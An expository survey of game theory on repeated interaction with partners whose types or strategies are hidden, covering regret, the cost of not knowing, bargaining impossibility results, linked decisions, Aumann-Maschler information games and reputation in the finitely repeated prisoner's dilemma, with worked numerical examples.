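# The cost of not knowing a partner's type in repeated interaction

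## The hidden type, the repeated game and how the cost is measured

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's outcome depends on what the others do. Much of its classical work assumes that the participants know one another's aims, but in long relationships they often do not. A new assistant has to guess how an employer likes things done, and a surgeon who joins a hospital has to guess whether a colleague would rather work fast or carefully. Wrong guesses reduce what the two gain from working together. Sometimes the loss fades within days, because the two learn from their mistakes, and sometimes it lasts as long as the relationship. Doubt about the other side can even help. One small example illustrates most of the terms that theorists use to distinguish these cases.

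### One operation and many

*On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate in Populations* (Bandyopadhyay, Çelikok and Loftin, 2025) uses the example of two surgeons who operate together, one experienced and one not. Each chooses a pace. In the table below, the rows are the experienced surgeon's choices and the columns are the colleague's. Each cell lists the experienced surgeon's payoff first.

| | Cautious | Balanced | Fast |
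|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7, 7 | 4, 5 | 3, 3 |
| Balanced | 4, 5 | 6, 6 | 5, 4 |
| Fast | 3, 3 | 5, 4 | 4, 2 |

Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2006) use *stage game* for the game that the same players repeat, which here is a single operation. The *repeated game* is the whole run, say a hundred operations over a year. The *history* is the record of what both players have done so far, such as "both cautious, then one fast and one cautious" after two operations. A *strategy* is a rule that assigns a next action, or probabilities over next actions, to every possible history. An example is "stay cautious until the other player speeds up, then speed up too", whereas "cautious" is only an action. After ten operations in which both players were cautious, neither can tell from the history whether the other is following that rule or is always cautious.

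A *Nash equilibrium* (Nash, 1950, *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games*) is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. If both surgeons work at a balanced pace, they get 6 each, and either one gets less by switching alone, so this is an equilibrium. Both working cautiously is also an equilibrium, at 7 each. An outcome is *Pareto-efficient* when no other outcome makes one player better off without making the other worse off, and only the cautious pair in this table is Pareto-efficient. The two surgeons could therefore stay at 6 each for years because neither has a reason to slow down first.

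### Types and priors

So far both surgeons can read the whole table. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, studied players who cannot. In one of his examples, two competing sellers don't know each other's costs. The obstacle was an infinite regress. What the first seller should charge depends on what she believes about her rival's costs, what she believes he believes about hers, and so on.

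Harsanyi got rid of the regress by adding an opening move, a lottery that settles each seller's costs and how much each knows about the other. Each seller sees only his or her own draw, but both know the odds. The draw is the player's *type* and the odds are the *prior*. All the beliefs about beliefs now follow from one probability distribution, and the ordinary tools of game theory apply again. The method relies on everyone's beliefs deriving from the same lottery, a strong assumption that Harsanyi keeps for most of the paper.

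Harsanyi's type covers anything a player privately knows, including finances and information. In a textbook example from MIT OpenCourseWare, a worker is either "High" or "Low" and the firm cannot tell which. Research on cooperation in repeated games mostly uses the word more narrowly to mean a player's private payoff function, or what the player wants. Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin (2025), in *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents*, describe it as a person's preferences for how shared tasks should get done.

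In the operating room, a surgeon's type is "experienced" or "inexperienced", and if half the hospital's surgeons are experienced, the prior is one half. An experienced surgeon who mistakes an inexperienced partner for an experienced one will choose the fast pace. Her payoff is then at most 5, when she could have got 7.

### Regret and commitment

To judge a player who has to learn during play (the *learner*, from here on, with the other player as the *partner*), theorists need something to compare the learner's earnings with. The usual yardstick is *external regret*: how much more the learner would have earned with the best single fixed action, had the partner's actions stayed the same. Write $a_t$ and $b_t$ for the actions of learner and partner in round $t$, and $u$ for the learner's payoff. After $T$ rounds the external regret is

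$$R_T = \max_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\, u(a, b_t) - u(a_t, b_t) \,\big].$$

A *no-regret learner* is one whose average regret, $R_T/T$, goes to zero whatever the partner does. Over enough operations, a surgeon who learns this way would do about as well as if she had used the best constant pace from the start and her colleagues had made the same choices. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024) point out in *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* that this guarantee is attractive because it assumes essentially nothing about the other player.

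External regret can mislead because it assumes the partner's actions would have stayed the same if the learner had acted differently. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players who cooperate get 2 each, two who defect get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets nothing. If the partner plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the learner's previous move, a learner who cooperates for 100 rounds earns 200. The partner also cooperates in all 100 rounds, and constant defection against those same actions would have earned 300, so the external regret is 100. But the learner could not have earned 300 by always defecting, because the partner would have defected from the second round on. The learner would have earned 3 once and 1 in each of the other 99 rounds, for a total of 102.

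This matters because people design learning rules to make external regret small. In the version of the game used in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026), two players who drive their external regret down end up defecting on each other and earn 0.2 a round, while two tit-for-tat players earn 0.6 a round even though their regret grows in every round. Other measures, such as the adaptive regret in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022), account for how the partner would have reacted.

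Another benchmark is the *Stackelberg value*, which is what a player gets by committing to a strategy first when the partner then plays the best response to it. If the experienced surgeon commits to a cautious pace, the colleague can earn 3, 5 or 7 and picks the cautious pace for 7, so the Stackelberg value is 7 and the pair avoids the equilibrium at 6. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) treats this value as the natural target in repeated play against a partner who is learning, since it is almost always attainable there. But choosing the right commitment requires knowing how the partner will respond, and the harm from a hidden type usually comes from not knowing this.

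### Preferences, strategy and conventions

Papers on cooperation with unknown partners can sound similar but differ in what the learner doesn't know. In the model of Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, the learner doesn't know the partner's preferences. Nature draws the partner's payoff function once, from a prior that the learner knows, and the partner then plays the sequence of actions that maximises its payoff against the learner's announced learning rule. The partner's behaviour is not a separate unknown, because it follows from the partner's preferences.

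Loftin and Oliehoek instead hide the partner's strategy. Their learner knows the full payoff table but not how the partner plays. In the prisoner's dilemma, a tit-for-tat player and an unconditional cooperator can have identical payoffs, and they behave identically against a learner who cooperates. The learner can tell them apart only by defecting, but a tit-for-tat player would respond by defecting in the next round, which would lower the learner's payoff in that round.

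A convention, the least obvious of the three, is an arbitrary pattern that members of a group use to coordinate and that outsiders do not know. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues describe two surgeons who meet for the first time and both operate cautiously. Over the next few operations, one speeds up while the other stays slow, and in this way they signal to each other how experienced they are. A convention is part of a strategy, but no one can deduce it from preferences, because a different signal would have worked just as well. Partners can also lack a convention even when they want the same outcome. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), a person and an assistant receive exactly the same reward but begin without a common language, so the person's actions have to both earn reward and communicate information.

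Bandyopadhyay and colleagues construct games in which learning one of these things does not reveal the rest. In one game, everyone's payoffs are common knowledge. Every action but one pays 1 to the player who takes it, whatever the other player does, and the remaining action pays nothing. Members of the group open with a sequence of moves as a challenge, to which other members know the correct reply. If the reply is wrong, the challenger takes the action that pays nothing for the rest of the game. An outsider fails despite knowing what these players want, because they don't know the correct reply.

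In another of their constructions, by contrast, the partner's payoff depends only on the learner's action. For one type of partner, the learner's action A is worth 2 and B is worth 4, and for the other type the values are swapped. Since partners cannot affect their own payoffs, they have no reason to act in a way that reveals their type, and both types may behave identically. A learner could then predict every move a partner will make and still have an even chance, in every round, of choosing the action worth less to the partner.

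A learner who is trying to serve the partner needs to know the partner's preferences. A learner who cares only about their own payoff can do without them if they know the partner's strategy, because the preferences affect that payoff only through the strategy.

### What ignorance costs

The *cost of not knowing* is a difference between two averages. One is the average welfare per round when the learner knows the partner's type. The other is the best average welfare that any strategy can reach when the type is hidden:

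$$C_T = W_T^{\text{known}} - W_T^{\text{hidden}},$$

with $T$ again the number of rounds and both terms averaged over the prior.

Suppose an assistant brings a drink every day to a person who always wants tea or always wants coffee. At the start, each preference is equally likely. The right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. An assistant who knew the preference would score 1 every day, so each wrong drink is a loss of 1. The relationship is meant to last 100 days.

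If the person complains about a wrong drink, the assistant makes at most one mistake. The chance of that mistake is one half, so the expected loss over 100 days is 0.5, or 0.005 a day, and the daily average falls as the number of days grows. If the person drinks whatever arrives and gives no sign, and the assistant never sees the score, the assistant learns nothing and the expected loss stays at 0.5 a day, or 50 in total. If the person leaves for good after the first wrong drink, there is a one-half chance that the first guess is wrong and all 100 days are lost. Otherwise the assistant repeats the right guess and loses nothing, so the expected loss is again 0.5 a day.

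| After a wrong drink, the person | Expected loss over 100 days | Loss per day | Value of learning the preference just before day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| complains | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0 |
| gives no sign | 50 | 0.5 | 49.5 |
| leaves for good | 50 | 0.5 | 0 |

The assistant knows equally little on the first morning in every row, but the cost of not knowing differs between rows. Silence and departure have the same cost per day but differ in the last column. With a silent person, a tip helps nearly as much on the second morning as on the first. With a person who leaves, the first cup fully reveals the preference, but the assistant can't use that knowledge if the person has left and doesn't need it if the guess was right. A tip would therefore help only if it arrived before the first mistake.

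Loftin and Oliehoek give an example similar to the departing drinker, except that the partner's strategy is hidden instead of their preference. The partner expects the learner to take a particular one of two actions. As long as the learner takes it, the two coordinate and the learner earns 2 a round. After a single deviation, the partner switches permanently to a safe action that gives the learner 1 a round from then on. The learner doesn't know which action the partner expects, so it can do no better than toss a coin at the start, which earns it 1.5 a round on average. Strategies that punish one deviation permanently are known as *grim triggers*. Loftin and Oliehoek argue that a partner might quite reasonably fall back on something safe when the other player does not behave as expected, though such strategies may seem far-fetched among people who want to cooperate.

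Real partners can move between rows of the table. Çelikok and colleagues describe a hypothetical team lead who brings an AI assistant into her software firm. Her colleagues tell the assistant about their personal constraints, but it keeps assigning work unfairly, so they stop mentioning them. The assistant does not ask, and the team lead eventually stops using it. The way the assistant handled the complaints led first to silence and then to departure, and nobody's preferences need have changed.

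In the tea example, both sides have shared one welfare score, but their payoffs can differ. If the assistant earns a fixed daily wage and the person drinks in silence, the assistant loses nothing by serving coffee to a tea drinker for 100 days, while the person still loses 0.5 a day on average. A guarantee for one measure of welfare may therefore be worth little for another, and papers differ in which they use. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues count the learner's own payoff. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues count the partner's, through a measure they call altruistic regret, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues count a reward that both sides share, through one they call assistance regret.

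Regret also differs from the cost of not knowing because it depends on how a particular player learns. An assistant who ignores complaints and keeps guessing at random loses 0.5 a day, although the cost of not knowing is only 0.005. The rest of the loss comes from failing to learn from the complaints. Regret is closer to the cost of not knowing when a proof shows that every possible learning rule falls short. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) proves a result of this kind. In each round, the learner commits to a strategy against a partner whose type is drawn afresh, and the learner doesn't know at the start which types are possible. If the learner sees only the partner's responses, no rule brings the average loss to zero, measured against the best commitment for someone who knows the game.

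Finally, the cost can be negative. The partner may treat a learner who knows their type differently from one who is still guessing, and both can end up worse off as a result. A person deciding alone never loses by knowing more, since they can always ignore what they know.

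## Equilibrium theory on what players with private preferences can achieve

A single complaint was enough to show the assistant what the tea drinker wanted, because the tea drinker had no reason to mislead it. A buyer haggling with a seller has a reason to hide how much she wants the object, since she will pay more if she admits it. Economists usually study such cases by assuming equilibrium, meaning that every player, whatever their type, already plays a best response to the others given the prior. They then calculate how much welfare the players can still achieve. Nobody in this approach has to learn how to play, so any remaining loss comes from the hidden preferences and the players' freedom to misrepresent them.

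### A single trade

Suppose a seller and a buyer each value the seller's object at some amount between 0 and 1. All amounts are equally likely, and each side knows only its own value. If each knew the other's value, they would trade whenever the buyer's was higher, and their expected combined gain would be 1/6.

*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves that no form of bargaining reaches this figure of 1/6 if either side can refuse to take part when it expects to lose and no outsider adds money. The proof uses the *revelation principle* to cover every procedure at once, including haggling and sealed bids. For any equilibrium of any procedure, a mediator could ask both sides for their values in private, work out what each would have done in that equilibrium, and carry out the result. Neither side would gain by lying, because the mediator plays the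 strategy that side would have chosen anyway. So if no mediator can reach 1/6 with honest reports, no procedure can.

Now let the mediator order a trade exactly when the buyer's value is higher. A seller with value $v$ then sells with probability $1-v$. She could also exaggerate slightly and collect whatever a seller with a slightly higher value collects, while giving up an object that is worth less to her. To keep her honest, the mediator has to let her expected gain rise as her value falls, at a rate equal to her probability of selling. Even if a seller with value 1 gains nothing, a seller with value $v$ must gain

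$$U(v) = \int_v^1 (1-t)\,dt = \frac{(1-v)^2}{2},$$

which averages 1/6 across sellers. The same calculation gives 1/6 for buyers. The mediator therefore has to leave the two sides 1/3 between them, but trade creates only 1/6, and an outsider would have to supply the rest.

Without an outsider, the best the two can do is to trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. The gap $d$ between the values has density $1-d$, so the expected gain is

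$$\int_{1/4}^{1} d\,(1-d)\,dd = \frac{9}{64},$$

or about 84% of 1/6. The cost of not knowing is the difference, 5/192, or about 0.026 per trade. The lost trades are numerous but small. With known values the two would trade half the time, and now they trade 28% of the time.

A simple procedure reaches this limit. Both sides name a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In one equilibrium, a seller with value $v$ asks for $\tfrac{2}{3}v + \tfrac{1}{4}$ and a buyer with value $v$ offers $\tfrac{2}{3}v + \tfrac{1}{12}$. A seller who values the object at 0.4 then asks for about 0.52 and a buyer who values it at 0.6 offers about 0.48, so they miss a trade worth 0.2. A fixed price of 1/2, which either side can accept or refuse, does a little worse, with an expected gain of 1/8, or 75% of what would be possible if both values were known.

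The theorem applies only when the buyer's and seller's possible values spread over overlapping ranges without gaps. Myerson and Satterthwaite give a counterexample in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, with even odds. Both gain from trade only when the seller's value is 1 and the buyer's is 3, and a fixed price of 2 leads them to trade in exactly that case. Private preferences therefore do not always cause a loss, even when people can lie about them.

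### New preferences every round

Two people who meet once cannot reward each other for honesty about how much they care. If they face many decisions together, they can trade one off against another. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) shows that the loss per decision from private preferences then becomes negligible, provided that preferences are drawn independently for each decision.

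One of their examples is a vote between options *a* and *b*. Each of two people prefers one option by either 1 or 2 units, with all four possibilities equally likely. When they disagree, they would like the person who cares more to prevail, but in a single vote both would claim a preference of 2. The best they can do is vote and toss a coin to break ties. In a quarter of votes, one person prefers *a* and the other *b*, and one cares by 2 units and the other by 1. The coin picks the wrong option in half of those votes, so they lose an average of 1/8 of a unit per vote.

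With two votes, each person can say which of the two matters more, and has no reason to lie about that. For a larger number of votes $K$, Jackson and Sonnenschein extend the idea into a budget of reports:

1. The players fix a Pareto-efficient rule that says what to do for every pair of types, such as "the stronger preference wins".
2. Each player receives a budget that matches the prior. If a type has probability 1/4, the player must report it in exactly a quarter of the $K$ rounds.
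3. In each round, both players report a type from what remains of their budgets, and the rule applies as if the reports were true.

A player can no longer exaggerate overall and can only swap reports between rounds, for instance by claiming a strong preference where it is weak and a weak one where it is strong. The other player's reports look statistically the same in every round, so the swap does not change what the other player can expect. If the swap made the first player better off, building it into the rule would be a Pareto improvement, which is impossible because the rule chosen in step 1 is efficient.

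The budget does force some lies. In 100 votes a player strongly prefers *a* about 25 times, but the number typically varies by about four, and the player has to misreport any excess. Jackson and Sonnenschein give the share of forced lies as on the order of $1/\sqrt{K}$. The loss per round therefore fades, but the total loss can still grow with $\sqrt{K}$. With the complaining tea drinker, by contrast, the assistant loses half a unit in total however long the relationship lasts. *A note on linked bargaining* improves the rate for buyers and sellers from polynomial to exponential by permitting a somewhat richer set of reports. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, found that the original definition of approximate truthfulness set too tight a bound. With a looser bound, the theorem holds and the fraction of lies still vanishes.

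The budget can make a player want to leave. Jackson and Sonnenschein consider a seller who faces 500 trades and happens to value the object at 0.7 or more in every one. Her budget would make her report low values in many rounds and sell at a loss, so she would rather not take part. They therefore let each player withdraw after all the reports are in, but only from all the rounds together. Such a run of high values is rare when $K$ is large, so the result still holds. It fails if players can withdraw from single rounds, because they can then use the option to manipulate the outcome.

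The results so far assume that somebody enforces the budget and that players' current preferences don't depend on past ones. Escobar and Toikka (2013), in *Efficiency in Games with Markovian Private Information*, drop both assumptions. In their leading example, two firms compete for one customer per period. Firm 1's cost is low or high, firm 2's is medium or very high, and each cost stays the same from one period to the next with probability $p$. The firms would jointly earn the most if the one with the lower cost always sold at the highest price the customer will pay. Firm 2 has the lower cost in a quarter of the periods.

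With persistent costs, a plain budget fails. Firm 2 can report a medium cost exactly when firm 1 reported a high cost in the previous period. It still reports "medium" half the time, as its budget requires, but now does so when firm 1's cost is probably still high. Suppose $p$ is 0.9, the customer pays 10, and the four costs are 1, 2, 4 and 6. If firm 2 reports honestly, it sells in 25% of periods and earns an average profit of 2. With this strategy, it sells in 45% of periods and earns an average of 2.7, even though it sometimes sells at a cost of 6.

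Escobar and Toikka's remedy is a statistical test of the patterns in each firm's reports as well as their totals. For every combination of last period's reports, it checks whether a firm's current reports are plausible given how its costs are known to change and what the other firm reports now. When a firm fails, randomly generated reports replace its own from then on. An honest firm almost always passes, whatever its rival does, and so secures roughly the profit it would earn if both were honest. That pair of profits is Pareto-efficient, so neither firm can do much better without pushing the other below what honesty would have secured.

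Without an enforcer, the firms rely on punishment. If firm 1 quotes the wrong price, firm 2 undercuts it for a while and then gets a larger share of the sales to make up for its losses. Escobar and Toikka prove that, in almost all games of this kind, sufficiently patient players can get close to any Pareto-efficient outcome that gives each player more than the others could limit them to by playing a fixed action. The result requires that players can talk and see each other's actions, that their types evolve independently, and that each player knows their own payoffs. Efficiency here counts only the players' payoffs and ignores the customer, who pays the monopoly price every time in the example.

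### Preferences that never change

Escobar and Toikka's theorem requires that every type can eventually turn into every other. They note that if types never change, Myerson and Satterthwaite's result implies that some games stay short of efficiency however patient the players are. A relationship can therefore be nearly efficient if it lasts much longer than preferences take to change, but may not be if preferences outlast it.

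For example, suppose the buyer's and the seller's values never change, and a new copy of the object comes up for sale every day. The whole relationship is then one large bargaining game, in which the share of days with a trade replaces the probability of trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite's argument applies unchanged, so the average gain cannot exceed 9/64 a day, however long the relationship lasts. A budget of reports does not help, because a seller whose value never changes has no frequencies of different values to check reports against.

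Not knowing a partner's value can cause losses even after the players learn it. When the seller with a value of 0.4 asks for 0.52 and the buyer with a value of 0.6 offers 0.48, they don't trade, and each can work out the other's value from the price. By the second day, both know that a deal is possible. But if they then made it, every seller would have had a reason to ask for more on the first day, since that would risk only one day's trade. To keep the first day's prices informative, the pair would have to keep missing trades they know are worthwhile.

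Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied this problem in the 1960s from the side of the player who knows something. They used *zero-sum* games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Total welfare in such a game is fixed, so the only question is how much private knowledge is worth to its owner. Renault (2008), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, presents their theory through small examples. A fair coin selects game A or game B, and only the informed player sees which. The two then play the selected game over and over. Each sees the other's actions, but the uninformed player does not see the payoffs. In the first example the informed player chooses the row and receives:

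| | A, Left | A, Right | B, Left | B, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In a single round the informed player should choose Top in game A and Bottom in game B, which earns 1/2 on average. But in a long game, the partner knows after one Top that the game is A and plays Right forever, so the informed player earns nothing more. The optimal strategy in the long game is to ignore the coin and choose Top or Bottom at random in every round. The partner then learns nothing, and the informed player keeps earning 1/4 a round.

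A change in the payoffs reverses the advice:

| | A, Left | A, Right | B, Left | B, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Here Top is safe in game A and Bottom is safe in game B. The informed player can use the information fully from the first round without loss, because the partner cannot use what the choice reveals to do harm. Ignoring the information would lower the informed player's payoff by 1/4 per round.

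Aumann and Maschler's formula covers both cases and everything between them. Let $p$ be the partner's belief that the game is A, and let $u(p)$ be what the informed player can secure per round when acting in the same way in both games. An informed player who reveals something splits the belief $p$ into several possible beliefs $p_s$, which arise with probabilities $\lambda_s$ and must average out to $p$. The long-run value of the game is the best such split:

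$$\operatorname{cav} u(p) = \max\Big\{ \sum_s \lambda_s\, u(p_s) \;:\; \sum_s \lambda_s\, p_s = p \Big\}.$$

On a graph, this is the *concave envelope* of $u$, the lowest curve without dips that lies on or above $u$. In the first table, $u(p) = p(1-p)$ has no dips, so splitting gains nothing. In the second, $u(p) = -p(1-p)$ dips in the middle, so the envelope is the flat line at 0, which full revelation achieves.

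Sometimes the informed player does best by revealing only part of what it knows. In another of Renault's examples, $u$ is 0 when the partner is certain or evenly split, and 1 when the partner thinks one game three times as likely as the other. The informed player picks one row to play in every round, choosing Top with probability 3/4 in game A and 1/4 in game B. A partner who sees Top raises the probability of A from 1/2 to 3/4 and can learn nothing further. The informed player earns 1 a round, but would earn 0 by revealing either nothing or everything.

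No strategy earns the informed player more than the envelope, because the partner's beliefs cannot keep moving. A partner who updates correctly cannot expect to change their mind in a particular direction, and this limits how much their belief can shift over the interaction. For two equally likely games, the average shift per round over $T$ rounds is at most $1/\sqrt{T}$. Once the belief has more or less settled, the informed player must act almost identically in both games, and so earns no more than $u$ at that belief.

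Few relationships are purely hostile. Hart (1982), in *Non-Zero-Sum Two-Person Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, keeps the same set-up but lets the two players' payoffs differ in any way, so that they may have something to gain from each other. He proves that every equilibrium of the infinitely long game amounts to a period of communication followed by a plan that reveals nothing more. While communicating, the informed player may signal through actions, and the two may hold lotteries that neither can rig. For instance, both pick heads or tails at random, and what follows depends on whether the picks match.

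For the plan to hold, both players must get at least what they could secure if the other turned hostile. For the informed player this is a demanding condition, because the partner has to threaten punishment without knowing whom to punish. If $a_k$ is the payoff of type $k$, and $\mathrm{val}(q)$ is what the informed player could secure in a hostile round by acting alike whatever the type, when the partner's belief is $q$, Hart requires

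$$\sum_k q_k\, a_k \;\ge\; \mathrm{val}(q) \quad \text{for every possible belief } q.$$

When this holds, the partner has a single punishment that holds all types down at once.

Shalev (1994) treats the case closest to a hidden preference, in which the uninformed player knows their own payoffs and is unsure only about the partner's. In this case, every equilibrium payoff can also arise from an equilibrium in which the informed player fully reveals their type. *Repeated games with incomplete information on one side* gives a computable geometric description of the equilibrium payoffs when players discount the future.

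Even when players reveal their types completely, the terms that follow must give no type a reason to pose as another. A firm can believe a worker who says that long hours are hard on her only if the lighter schedule comes with a drawback, such as lower pay, that would make a worker who does not mind long hours turn it down. If the firm cannot adjust pay, it may have to give her too little work or too much.

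Patience is also a preference, and people rarely know how patient a partner is. *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (Maor and Solan, 2018) examines a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each player 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other player gets 0. A *discount factor* $\lambda$ is the weight a player puts on the next round relative to the current one. A player who defects against a partner who responds by defecting forever gains 1 now and loses 2 in every later round, so cooperation is worthwhile if $\lambda$ is at least 1/3.

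If the partner's discount factor is hidden, even a patient player will cooperate only if she thinks the partner is likely enough to do the same. In this game the required probability is $(1-\lambda)/(2\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the player's own discount factor. A player with $\lambda = 0.9$ needs a probability of about 6%, and a player with $\lambda = 0.4$ needs 75%. Suppose each player's discount factor is 0.4 with probability 0.7 and 0.1 otherwise. Two players at 0.4 would cooperate forever if they knew each other's discount factors. Without that knowledge, each puts the chance that the partner will cooperate at no more than 70%, which is below the required 75%, so both defect forever and get 1 a round instead of 3.

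That outcome depends on the unforgiving strategies that Maor and Solan chose for their simplicity. They give an example in which players cannot cooperate from the first round but can cooperate after first signaling their patience. They also ask whether a small amount of doubt about a partner's patience reduces cooperation only slightly. The answer depends on how "small" is defined, because a player must also consider what the partner believes about the player's own patience, and so on. Under one natural definition, players in every game can achieve nearly the same cooperation as when patience is known. Under another, this holds in the prisoner's dilemma and some similar games, but not in general.

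### Doubt that sustains cooperation

In some games, doubt about the partner makes both players better off. Suppose two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma a known number of times. In each round, mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other gets −1. In the last round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Cooperating in the round before therefore can't lead to cooperation later, so both defect then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so two players who know each other to be rational defect throughout and earn nothing.

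*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) adds a small doubt about one of the players, the partner. With probability $\delta$ the partner can only play tit-for-tat, and otherwise the partner is rational. The partner knows which is the case, but the other player, the doubter, does not. The paper's argument that this doubt greatly changes the outcome is roughly as follows.

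If a rational partner defects when tit-for-tat would have cooperated, both players know from then on that the partner is rational, and the remaining rounds are worth 0 by the backward reasoning above. So the partner can get at most 2 from a betrayal, and only once.

The doubter can always cooperate until the partner first defects and then defect to the end. With $n$ rounds left, this earns $n$ against tit-for-tat and at least −1 against a rational partner, so the doubter can expect at least $\delta n - 1$. This is large if enough rounds are left, even when $\delta$ is tiny.

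A rational partner who imitates tit-for-tat never ends up more than 3 behind the doubter, because tit-for-tat loses at most one unanswered defection. Imitation therefore also has a value that grows with $n$, while the value of betrayal stays at 2. If a lone defector gets $a$ and the victim gets $b$, imitation is strictly better as long as

$$n > \frac{2a - 4b + 2\delta}{\delta}.$$

Far from the end, then, the rational partner behaves exactly like tit-for-tat, and the doubter learns nothing about the partner's type. But each defection by the doubter would meet with retaliation, so the doubter can afford only a limited number of them. Kreps and colleagues conclude that the total number of rounds with any defection has a ceiling that depends on $\delta$ and the payoffs but not on the length of the game. This holds in every *sequential equilibrium*, one in which each move is optimal given what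 the player should believe by then. If one also sets aside equilibria that are worse for both players than another equilibrium, nobody defects while more than one round beyond the threshold in the formula remains. For the payoffs above ($a = 2$, $b = -1$), this gives:

| Chance that the partner can only play tit-for-tat | Defection possible only in the last | Cooperative rounds out of 1,000, at least |
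|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83 rounds | 917 |
| 5% | 163 rounds | 837 |
| 1% | 803 rounds | 197 |

Kreps and colleagues stress that the limits are loose. For one set of payoffs, the limit is 10 rounds even when the partner is certain to play tit-for-tat, although one would then expect defection only in the last round.

In the top row of the table, the cost of not knowing is negative, at about −0.8 a round. If the partner's type were known, the players would earn nothing in the 90% of cases with a rational partner and about 1 a round in the others, or 0.1 on average. With the type hidden, they earn more than 0.9. An honest announcement by a rational partner at the start would therefore destroy nearly all the value of the relationship.

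Cooperation can continue even when a player knows that the partner is rational and only imitating tit-for-tat. Kreps and colleagues describe a case in which the partner is almost certainly rational and the other player almost certainly knows it, but the partner isn't sure that the other player knows. The partner keeps imitating tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving the other player, who pretends to be deceived because both benefit. Cooperation can break down from the start only once the partner's rationality is *common knowledge*, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on.

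Doubt about a partner's type can sustain cooperation only if the partner might be someone who rewards cooperation and punishes defection. A small chance that the partner cooperates unconditionally would achieve nothing, because such a partner never retaliates and the other player could defect without risk.

No set of single-round payoffs would make a rational player follow tit-for-tat, so Kreps and colleagues also consider doubt about a player's preferences over the outcomes of a single round. Each player thinks there is a small chance that the other prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperative partner. In one equilibrium both cooperate until the last few rounds, but in another they defect throughout. Cooperation is unavoidable, by contrast, when a player might be following tit-for-tat. Cooperation based on hidden preferences also requires both players to be in doubt. If it is common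 knowledge that one of them prefers to exploit, that player will defect in the last round, so even a partner who prefers mutual cooperation has no reason to cooperate then, and the same reasoning rules out cooperation in each earlier round.

Doubt about other features of the game can have a similar effect. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very slight lack of common knowledge about the number of rounds is enough for cooperation. The same slight doubt also allows almost any outcome that gives both players at least what they could secure alone, including many that are worse than full cooperation. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the reputation model in the laboratory and found that it predicted behaviour fairly well.

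### What the results take for granted

All of these theorems assume that the players share a correct prior, and some of them depend heavily on it. The budget of reports has to match the true frequencies. If a player has a strong preference in half of all rounds and the budget allows for a quarter, the player must misreport in at least a quarter of the rounds, and adding rounds does not reduce that share. Aumann and Maschler's informed player also has to know what the partner believes. *A 2-Person Game with Lack of Information on 1½ Sides* shows that their results no longer hold when the informed player is unsure of this. Such a game may not have a value, that is, a payoff that one player can guarantee and the other can stop them from exceeding.

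The theorems also assume that players reason without mistakes and expect the same of each other, apart from the odd types that the model allows for. Crawford (2015), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, replaces equilibrium among buyers and sellers with *level-k* thinking, in which each person assumes that the other reasons one step less far. Their beliefs about each other are then predictably wrong, and how wrong depends on the bargaining procedure. One therefore can't safely study only procedures in which traders report their values honestly, as Myerson and Satterthwaite do. Under that restriction, much of their analysis still holds, but the best procedures now exploit the traders' mistaken beliefs. None of these theorems addresses whether players who start with wrong beliefs can learn to play an equilibrium.

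Finally, players have to select an equilibrium. Jackson and Sonnenschein largely avoid this problem because every equilibrium of their budget scheme comes close to the target. Escobar and Toikka prove only that a nearly efficient equilibrium exists, and there may be poor ones too. Players can also fail to coordinate on the same equilibrium. The two surgeons had one equilibrium worth 7 each and another worth 6 each, but if the experienced surgeon works cautiously while her colleague works at a balanced pace, they get 4 and 5.

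## Learning theory on what play can teach about a partner

The two surgeons could each expect a different equilibrium because equilibrium theory doesn't explain how either would come to expect a particular pace from the other. People who have just met can learn what to expect only from each other's actions. Learning theory studies how much they can learn this way and what they lose in the meantime. Most of its results concern a partner's strategy rather than their preferences.

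### Updating beliefs about a partner

A *Bayesian* learner starts with a prior over the strategies a partner might use and revises it after every round. Suppose two players each choose Heads or Tails, and the learner thinks the partner is equally likely to play Heads every time, to play Tails every time, or to toss a fair coin. A single Heads rules out "always Tails" and raises the probability of "always Heads" to 2/3. After three Heads in a row, that probability is 8/9, and the learner gives another Heads a 94% probability.

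Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, prove that with this kind of updating, the learner's predictions of future play become accurate in the long run if the prior gives any positive probability to the partner's actual strategy. Game theorists call this condition a *grain of truth*. The result holds for strategies of any complexity, including ones that react to the learner.

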